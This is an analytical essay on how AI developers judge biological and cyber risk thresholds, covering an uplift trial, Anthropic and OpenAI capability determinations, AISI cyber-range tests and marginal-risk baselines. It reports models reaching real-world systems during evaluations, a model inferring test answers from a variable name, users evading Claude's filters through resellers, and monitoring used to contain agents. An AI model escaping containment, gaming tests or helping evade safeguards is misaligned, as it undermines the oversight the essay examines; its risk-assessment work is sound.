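Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy or keep a sample free of contamination, which people usually learn by watching someone and practising. Some people therefore think that a lack of advice isn't a novice's main obstacle. If they are right, a model can outscore experts on every written test without getting a novice much closer to a weapon.

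The trial offers some support for this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as one would expect if people needed to see the work done. Participants who used the models more heavily were no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the internet group became more confident that an AI model would have helped them.

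But the best evidence against the view comes from the same trial. 55% of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, though this was supposed to be the task that required a mentor. They had much more trouble assembling DNA, and a good part of that task is working out on paper which pieces and chemicals to use. The models often got these wrong. Their users asked for materials sooner than the internet group but chose correctly at about the same rate. The problem was bad advice rather than poor lab technique, and a better model could correct it. Hong and colleagues mention newer, specialised biology systems that make far fewer such errors.

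The participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong in an experiment. They had only 156 hours in the laboratory, about four working weeks, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy assumed an attacker with up to a year.

The trial also made the work easier by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory, simplifying the DNA work and letting them work openly. An attacker would need to set up the laboratory and combine the steps, and the trial provides almost no evidence about either.

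A lack of hands-on skill looks like a real obstacle for novices, but it could shrink and isn't always the largest. A developer shouldn't cite it as a reason to expect better models to remain harmless, because some of the failures in 2025 were due to the models' shortcomings. A high test score doesn't show that the obstacle has gone, either. The dispute matters less for the higher threshold, since a well-funded team can hire people with laboratory experience. Such a team might lack a specialist's judgement, and Anthropic's testers say its models still fall short there.

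### Stronger models before the results

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, so most of the evidence concerns models that were already being replaced during the trial. By the end of 2026, those models were more than a year old.

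The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage, but it is poor evidence that Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would not, because newer models may have overcome the weaknesses that held the older ones back. If the trial had instead shown that the 2025 models greatly helped novices, people could reasonably have assumed that stronger models would help at least as much.

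The length of trials is a problem for demonstrated achievability as a rule for release. If a company releases a new model every few months and a good trial takes eight months, the evidence will always be about an earlier model. The company could wait for a trial of each new model, but that would delay every release, even of models that turn out to be safe.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift instead. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift changes with scores on standard tests, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. They would run another human trial only to check the forecasts, or when the predicted uplift was too high. The idea is sensible, but it needs comparable trials on models of different strength, and so far there are very few. It also assumes that the relationship between scores and uplift stays the same. In the Boston trial, people gained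 little from models with excellent test scores, and nobody knows at what score that would change.

Measuring progress through the steps may give useful results sooner. Almost everyone completes some steps and hardly anyone completes them all, so researchers learn more from each participant by recording progress than by counting only those who complete every step. They could run shorter trials with fewer people, but they would then have to argue that completing more steps makes a weapon more likely.

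### Where Anthropic places its current models

Anthropic has based its judgements this year mainly on planning exercises, interviews with experts and automated tests. Its lower weapons threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model that fits this description might well have crossed the threshold as it stood before Anthropic rewrote it in late May.

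In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it reached a similar conclusion about Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic wrote that it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, whereas it had "judged" that Mythos 5.1 had them. The difference in wording probably means little, since the two models are so similar, but a reader can't tell whether the company thinks it has established the capability or is only being careful.

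An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but criticises how Anthropic reached that decision. The judgement may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that in one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, the people the model was compared with had two to ten times its resources, so its score may understate its ability. Finally, Anthropic reported no outside testing for biology, though it had let outside organisations test the model for some other risks. This last criticism seems the most serious, because it is especially important for other experts to repeat a judgement that depends on a few people's opinions.

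On 9 November, Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts the method. He thinks there is only a small chance that such a modest improvement took the model over the threshold. But he worries that someone will eventually find a way round the models' characteristic failures and suddenly make them much more useful, and he isn't convinced that these exercises would reveal this in advance. He also wants Anthropic to explain what kind of higher number would have led it to decide that the model had crossed the threshold.

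The planning exercise shows why it matters to set a threshold in advance. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the graders' estimate of the work involved rose from 8.4 to 15 days, while the highest feasibility score to date remained 3 out of 10. If Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, a score of 6 would count against the model, outsiders could see how close the model was to that threshold. Without such a figure, the company could still reasonably say that the model's judgement was too poor, even if the time estimate doubled.

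### What reported misuse adds

Evidence from actual users avoids some of the problems with substitutes because users choose their own tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could also contribute to weapons. Most worked in state-supported programmes, and they reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, often by disguising their location or using resellers. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and the work could also have led to vaccines or medicines.

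Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but it did not prevent all the help. In the first case, its filters blocked the requests it had identified, but the operator of the service behind them returned within days and used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. In the second, the filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In the remaining three, the work mostly went ahead. One user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons, not to catch trained scientists doing ambiguous research.

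None of this shows that Claude can help anyone make a weapon. Speeding up a grant application takes far less capability than replacing a world-leading specialist, and none of the five cases involved Anthropic's strongest models. The cases are also a selection of the most notable ones that Anthropic detected. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the names of the institutions and most technical details, but outsiders can't check its interpretation without them.

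The cases are more informative about the threat model. A plausible path to harm requires an attacker who has the right resources and would use the model, and developers have usually had to assume that such people exist. In these cases, trained scientists, some of whom apparently had access to dangerous organisms, went to considerable trouble to use American models. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its controls, not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. The cases make the beginning of the path to CB-2 more credible, but the experts who grade the plans still have to judge how much closer the model brings such a team to a new weapon.

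## What can be shown about cyberattack capability

Testers can demonstrate a cyberattack far more directly than a biological one, because they can lawfully let a model attack real software on their own machines. They can also usually tell whether the attack succeeded. In many tests, they place a secret on the target that only an intruder could read, then check whether the model retrieved it. When a model finds a new flaw in a real product, the product's maintainers can check the finding themselves.

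Unlike the Boston laboratory trial, these tests can also produce results soon after a new model comes out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of its release. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. But AISI spent five months building the simulated network for the test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

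Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is itself risky if the testers can't keep the model on their own machines. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods.

### Three decisions in four weeks

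An exploit is a working way to use a software flaw against a system, and a hardened system is one with extra defences. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human intervention.
2. It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

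On 6 August 2026, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Because OpenAI requires safeguards at Critical even during development, the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

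The precautions increased computing costs and delayed work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If a monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 18 August a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold. The threshold was only one cause of delay. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

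On 1 September, 25 days after announcing its suspicion, OpenAI determined that Astra met the Critical level. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier under the new security requirements, so the determination seems to have changed little about how the company developed its models, and much less than acting on the suspicion had.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required building an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. Under Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission against themselves, the figures were 7.4% with the standard safeguards and 76.9% under Daybreak Blue.

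These rates cover ordinary requests, but a determined attacker would try to trick Astra. OpenAI itself found some new ways to get the model's help with exploits, and then worked to block them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

### The evidence behind the determination

OpenAI used automated tests to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had experts supervise longer attacks on real software. It also commissioned tests from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. The table gives the main results that can be compared directly.

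| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code; 262 tasks, up to four attempts each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Meet 226 attack objectives on real software and hardware | 86 solved | 34 solved |
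| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios | 59% average success | 27% average success |

Astra's best-known score, 100% on ExploitBench, is among the weakest evidence of its cyberattack capability. The test covers 41 known flaws in one browser component, and the model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was working on, so it used a different known flaw that it recalled from its training. This shows useful knowledge, but not that the model can find new flaws.

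Sandbox Bench is more informative because all but one of the software flaws in it were previously unknown, so Astra could hardly have remembered the answers. But this software is only one of the layers of protection OpenAI relies on, so breaking it is easier than breaking into the whole system.

The tests on a browser and an operating system come closest to the wording of the first condition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. They could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release and asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system,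 Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

One advantage of testing software is that mistakes in the test can be fixed quickly. In the browser test, the experts found that their first target was too easy, replaced it with the real one, and had a new result within a day. Hong and colleagues could not have corrected their trial that quickly if they had learned afterwards that one of the laboratory tasks was unrealistically simple.

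### Whether this amounts to "many hardened" systems

OpenAI's summary of what Astra can do closely follows the first condition, so the determination depends heavily on what "many", "hardened" and "critical" mean. OpenAI gives no number for "many".

The case in favour rests on the variety of the targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, besides the browser and the operating system, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a modern mobile phone. These products have little in common, so one lucky discovery can't explain the results. Browsers and operating systems are also among the software that security researchers examine most closely, so a model that can break them without guidance can probably break many less-studied products. All these results are lower bounds on what Astra can do.

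The case against comes largely from the same outside evaluator, Irregular, which concluded that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". When Astra broke into a browser component in Irregular's tests, the browser's sandbox was switched off, so the attack would not have been complete on an ordinary computer. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest category.

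Seven challenges are too few to settle the matter. If Astra had a 35% chance on each one, and the results were independent, it would still fail all seven about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.35)^7 ≈ 0.05

The Elite result therefore makes a high success rate unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Irregular's predictions of difficulty were also imperfect. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard.

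OpenAI describes "several" expert-led tests on real targets but reports results for only two. The evidence is strong if the experts tried only those two targets and Astra broke both, but much weaker if they tried ten and Astra broke two. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the names of products that might still be vulnerable, but it could have published the number of failures without helping an attacker.

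The word "critical" is also hard to apply. OpenAI's disaster scenarios include disruption of industrial control systems and a major intrusion into international finance. A flaw in a popular browser or operating system could contribute to either, since industrial operators and banks use ordinary software too. But shutting down a power station takes much more than getting into one computer, and testers can't attack a working power station to see what happens.

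On balance, the evidence shows that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-defended products without help. Its ability to do so in "many" critical systems is inferred from those results. The inference seems more likely right than wrong, and OpenAI was justified in acting on it, but a strict reading of demonstrated achievability would have required tests on more targets and a full count of the failures.

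### A network with nobody defending it

Better evidence for the second condition arrived three months after the release. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models received an objective and had to work out everything else. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while Sol never did. The original Astra completed 11 runs, and a twelfth ended early because of a fault in the test infrastructure.

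Eleven successes in a row are strong evidence that Astra can reliably break into this network. If its true success rate there were below about 76%, a streak this long would occur less than 5% of the time. But the runs all used the same network, so they are little evidence of how many others Astra could break into. The expert-led tests cover different products but don't measure how reliably Astra would succeed on each.

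AISI had also made the network easier to attack than it intended. Zorz explains that a configuration mistake let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off one set of protections for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Most importantly, no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. The models' own safeguards were off as well.

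A real organisation has a chance to notice an intruder and respond, so the probability of serious harm from one attempt depends on two things:

P(harm) = P(break-in) × P(defenders fail to stop it, given a break-in)

The tests mostly measure the first factor. The little evidence on the second suggests that Astra had not improved much. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for Sol. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the network's design, thinks attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC's warning that the result doesn't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that these models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its recommended security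 standards.

A high failure rate is less reassuring when attacks are cheap, because an attacker can make many attempts. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model breaks into 80% of the networks it attacks and defenders stop 95% of those break-ins before they do serious damage. Only 4% of attacks would then cause serious damage. But a successful run by the original Astra cost AISI a median of $429. At that price, someone could attack 100 networks for about $43,000 and expect to seriously damage four of them. The real number would probably be lower because defenders share warnings after the first few attacks.

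### Attacks outside the laboratory

By November 2026 there was also evidence from real attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software that security professionals had designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. The tools did make their attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

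The rise began in the same month as Astra's release, but little connects the two. Illegal resellers might have sold access to almost any model, possibly including Astra. But the first condition requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and the attacks used none, so they don't confirm OpenAI's determination. They don't count against it either, because the safeguards on the public version are meant to stop attackers from using those abilities.

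Evidence of this kind also arrives late. In September, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation in early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements may all be correct, because they are based on different counts. But a developer who looked for evidence of harm in October would have found little, although the rise had already begun.

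The attacks also show a limit of the Critical level, since both of its conditions require something new, either an unknown flaw or a novel strategy. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, attributed the growing danger to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit at scale. A model could contribute to a great deal of damage through such weaknesses without meeting either condition. The Critical level may be a sensible place for the strictest safeguards, but a model below it may still need some safeguards to be released safely.

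### One standard for two kinds of danger

OpenAI also tested Astra for its Critical level in biology, but had no equivalent of the browser test. It used four tests in which the model predicted the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect the way it works. Astra fell short of the indicative score on all four, narrowly on one and by a wide margin on the others. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of those scores, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. It had just retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model could infer the number of correct answers from the name of a variable in the test environment.

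Even if Astra had passed all four, that would not have shown it could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI had working attacks on real products. Nobody can safely rehearse the worst cyberattacks either, but cybersecurity testers can get much closer to the harm before they have to rely on inference.

A developer that required every danger to be shown achievable could restrict a model for its cyber abilities once testers had broken into enough real systems, but never for helping to create new pathogens. The rule would be most lenient about the harm that is hardest to reverse, only because that harm is the hardest to test.

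The "cannot be ruled out" standard also works differently for cyber and biological capabilities. OpenAI applied it to Astra's cyber abilities as a temporary precaution, then replaced it with a finding in less than four weeks. Anthropic had no test decisive enough to end its biological precautions for Claude Opus 4 as quickly.

A consistent policy should set the same tolerance for error for every danger, adjusted for the severity of the harm, but vary the evidence it requires. In cybersecurity, a developer can reasonably impose temporary controls on suspicion and then require a demonstration, because a serious attempt at one takes only days or weeks. If well-equipped testers try hard on many targets and fail, their failure is some evidence that the model lacks the capability. In biology, the developer has to decide based on a credible path to harm.

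## The baseline against which added danger is measured

When OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a browser, they learned that such an attack was feasible with Astra, but not that it was feasible only because of Astra. To show that, they would have had to establish that nobody could have made the attack at a similar cost by other means, such as a rival's model, ordinary hacking tools or a team of specialists. Testers can't try every alternative.

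In the Boston laboratory trial, a few novices with AI models finished the three core tasks, so the tasks were feasible with those models. But about as many finished them with only the internet, so the models weren't necessary.

Let pₘ again be an attacker's chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance without it. Whether a harm is feasible with the model depends only on pₘ. For the harm to be feasible only because of the model, p₀ must also be close to zero. The baseline is what the attacker has without the model, so it determines p₀, and the choice of baseline can change whether the same model looks dangerous.

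### Meta's "uniquely enable"

Meta's first framework (2025) required the stricter of these two claims for its highest risk rating. It rated a model Critical if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, one of the paths to catastrophe that Meta had worked out in advance. Meta defined this to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model.

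The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked in its short critique *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) whether a model would still count as unique if another model could do the same, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon. It also objected that the framework required a model to have all the capabilities a scenario called for, so a model that helped with a single important step would not qualify.

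Under a literal reading of Meta's definition, a model doesn't uniquely enable a scenario if a rival's model also enables it. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is Critical, because attackers could carry out the scenario with either one. Experts who could already make a weapon are less of a problem for the definition, because Meta specified the attackers in its biological scenarios. One scenario involves small groups with low or moderate skill. The fact that a virologist could make the weapon doesn't mean such a group could, unless it can recruit the virologist.

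Meta also had restrictions below Critical, which weakens the criticism somewhat. It rated a model High if the model gave "significant uplift" without enabling a whole scenario, and would not release it unless the risk could be reduced to moderate. But rivals' models could affect this rating too. Meta defined an uplift study as one in which the control group has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If those include an equally dangerous model from a rival, Meta's model will show no uplift, and Meta could rate it Moderate and release it. Rivals' models also affected which models the framework covered. In one place Meta applied it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but in the appendix only to models that exceed them.

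Meta's case for the wording was that a capability alone doesn't make a model dangerous. Graduate-level knowledge of biology is on Meta's list of capabilities that could help with a weapon, but it also makes a model useful to students. Meta wanted to restrict only the models that would actually enable harm. This argument has some merit, especially because the consequence was to stop development, and a company can reasonably want to know that such a drastic step would prevent harm.

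Meta's second argument is weaker. Meta described each scenario as an essential part of the path to catastrophe, so a barrier remains if a model doesn't uniquely enable the scenario. That is true if the model can't enable the scenario at all, but not if a rival's model can enable it too, because then the barrier is already gone.

### "Substantially contribute"

Meta changed the main test on 7 April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is rated High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it would be "a material factor" in the outcome. Several models can be material factors in the same outcome, so the existence of a rival's model no longer automatically rules out a High rating for Meta's.

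The old phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one of the two criteria for Critical. A model is Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta still defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" but dropped the sentence about "this particular model". It recorded the new wording in its change log without giving a reason.

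The thresholds became easier to cross, but the stated consequences became milder. The consequence for Critical changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be smaller than it appears, because the old version also provided for mitigation at both levels.

The new test is easier to apply. In one cyber scenario, Meta will rate a model High if an agent produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Testers can check this without finding out whether any other model could do it. But Meta has not settled on a single baseline. It now decides which dangers to cover by asking, much as OpenAI does, whether anyone could cause the harm without general-purpose AI. Yet its definition of an uplift study still lets the control group use existing AI models, as it did in 2025.

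### Search engines, old models and current models

Meta is not unusual in this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and GovAI's researchers both find that developers use a variety of baselines, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that they don't consistently specify which one they mean. That paper separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The name "pre-AI" is a little misleading, since capable chatbots existed in 2023, but the distinction matters because only the post-AI baseline changes as new models are released.

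According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, studies of biological and cyber risks usually use internet search as the comparison. OpenAI's biology threshold refers to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. Other companies use what is available now. Microsoft's 2025 framework counts "currently available open-weights models" among the alternatives, as quoted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Amazon's refers to publicly available research and "existing tools, such as internet search". That baseline also changes, because the tools that exist differ from year to year and may include other models.

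An invented example shows what a moving baseline can conceal. Suppose a novice with internet search has a 5% chance of completing a weapon. Six models then come out, and each raises the chance by a fifth compared with the one before. After n models the chance is

pₙ = 5% × 1.2ⁿ

| Model | Novice's chance of success | Percentage points added | Multiple of the original chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | | 1.00 |
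| First | 6.0% | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| Second | 7.2% | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Third | 8.6% | 1.4 | 1.73 |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 1.7 | 2.07 |
| Fifth | 12.4% | 2.1 | 2.49 |
| Sixth | 14.9% | 2.5 | 2.99 |

Together, the six models nearly triple the chance, although none looks dangerous compared with its predecessor. A developer that objects only to increases of more than a quarter over the previous model would release all six. If the pattern continued, it would even release the sixteenth, which would raise the chance to 92%. The third model would already exceed a limit of 1.5 times the original level.

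In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic worried about this kind of creep between their own successive models. It is harder to notice when the models come from different companies, because each company sees only its own small step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. The earlier paper on intolerable risks called the practice a "slippery slope" that could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, which the formula above produces.

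The third column also shows the problem with limiting the percentage increase. Each model is 20% more dangerous than the last, but the sixth adds two and a half times as many percentage points as the first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

A fixed baseline also has a statistical advantage. Researchers would need about 3,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the fifth and sixth models, but only about 140 per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the sixth model and internet search.

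Fixed baselines get harder to reproduce as they age. Search engines now show AI-written answers, companies retire old models, and volunteers who have used chatbots for years can't forget what they learned from them. Researchers may have to estimate what a person could have done in 2021 or 2023 instead of measuring it.

A fixed baseline also doesn't show what would happen if a developer withheld its model. If the first model in the example dates from 2023, success is three times as likely with the sixth model as with internet search, about two and a half times as likely as with the best model of 2023, and only 1.2 times as likely as with its closest competitor. The first two figures measure how much danger AI has added, and the third measures how much of that danger the newest developer could prevent by withholding its model. A developer should publish both kinds of figure, but a threshold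 meant to limit the total danger has to use a fixed baseline.

### The argument from marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what other models and tools already pose. The argument from marginal risk became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted critics to show how much danger such a model added beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines. This was a useful correction at the time, because a model that only repeats what is in a library book adds very little danger.

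Companies now also apply the argument to one another's models. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six that did so, explicitly or implicitly, including Google DeepMind. Its September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models that were also less secure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score for defining its risk tolerance because the new version let it justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

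Anthropic has taken rivals' behaviour into account since its first policy. In 2023 it would loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, as Williams and colleagues show, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

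Under its current policy, Anthropic may rely partly on marginal risk even when it thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. In that case its risk report must cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

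If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the executives who normally do. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. These conditions are good for making the decision visible, but none limits how much risk Anthropic may add.

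Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on its competitors. Once its models can automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models is containing the risk. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even then.

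In April 2025, OpenAI added its own provision for adjusting its safeguards in response to another developer's system. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support that last claim. Fortune (2025) described the provision more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

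OpenAI also considers its rivals in ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions don't apply to this factor, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment.

### When everyone can point to someone else

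One objection to measuring a model's added risk against other available models is that every developer can argue that its own model adds none. Suppose three companies offer equally helpful models with equally weak safeguards, and access to any one of them raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 15%. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another and the chance stays at 15%, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. But if all three withdraw, the chance falls to 5%, so together they have added ten percentage points of risk.

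Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

OpenAI's third condition prevents the simplest version of this circle. The company with the weakest safeguards can't use the provision, because no rival's safeguards are weaker. But every other company can still lower its safeguards to just above that level, so the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for the industry. The danger is greater if companies count models that rivals have not yet released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then act recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI avoids this by requiring confirmation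 that the rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic's 2024 rule also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold.

Companies may also be wrong about their rivals. They have to judge a rival's model, often from published scores that aren't comparable with their own, and safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it would have had even more trouble with another company's model. Competitive pressure gives a company a reason to overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards.

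Even an accurate comparison may not show that the extra risk is small. For misuse, Williams and colleagues point out that the extra risk is small only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since different models have different strengths.

The argument is weakest for loss of control, where the danger comes from the models themselves. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. The second developer has almost doubled the risk, and the existence of the first model does not justify the increase.

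### What one company's restraint can achieve

Anthropic replies that restraint by one company may achieve little and could do harm. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

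For misuse, this reply has real force. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers a 15% chance of success, and a second company is deciding whether to protect an equally capable model. If every attacker would simply use the rival's model, the second company's safeguards change nothing. If one attacker in five would not find the rival's model or manage to use it, and so would still have only a 5% chance, the average falls to

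0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%

The safeguards prevent two of the ten added percentage points. That reduction easily justifies a filter, whose burden Anthropic found acceptable, but may not justify abandoning a model with large benefits. The marginal-risk argument therefore justifies continuing development much better than it justifies omitting ordinary safeguards.

The argument is also stronger when the rival has published its model's weights than when it offers the model only as a service. Anthropic defines marginal risk in terms of the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, and a service's risks are hardly unavoidable if its owner could quickly fix them. A company that lowers its safeguards in response also gives the rival less reason to improve its own.

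None of this solves the problem of the six successive models. If each comes from a different company and the limit is 1.5 times the original danger, the first two companies use up nearly all of the allowance. The third has to hold its model back, although it is no bigger an increase in danger than theirs were. If it does, the next company can release an equally dangerous model and break the limit anyway. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies governed all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. A limit on the total danger needs outside governance of this kind, because no developer can keep to it alone.

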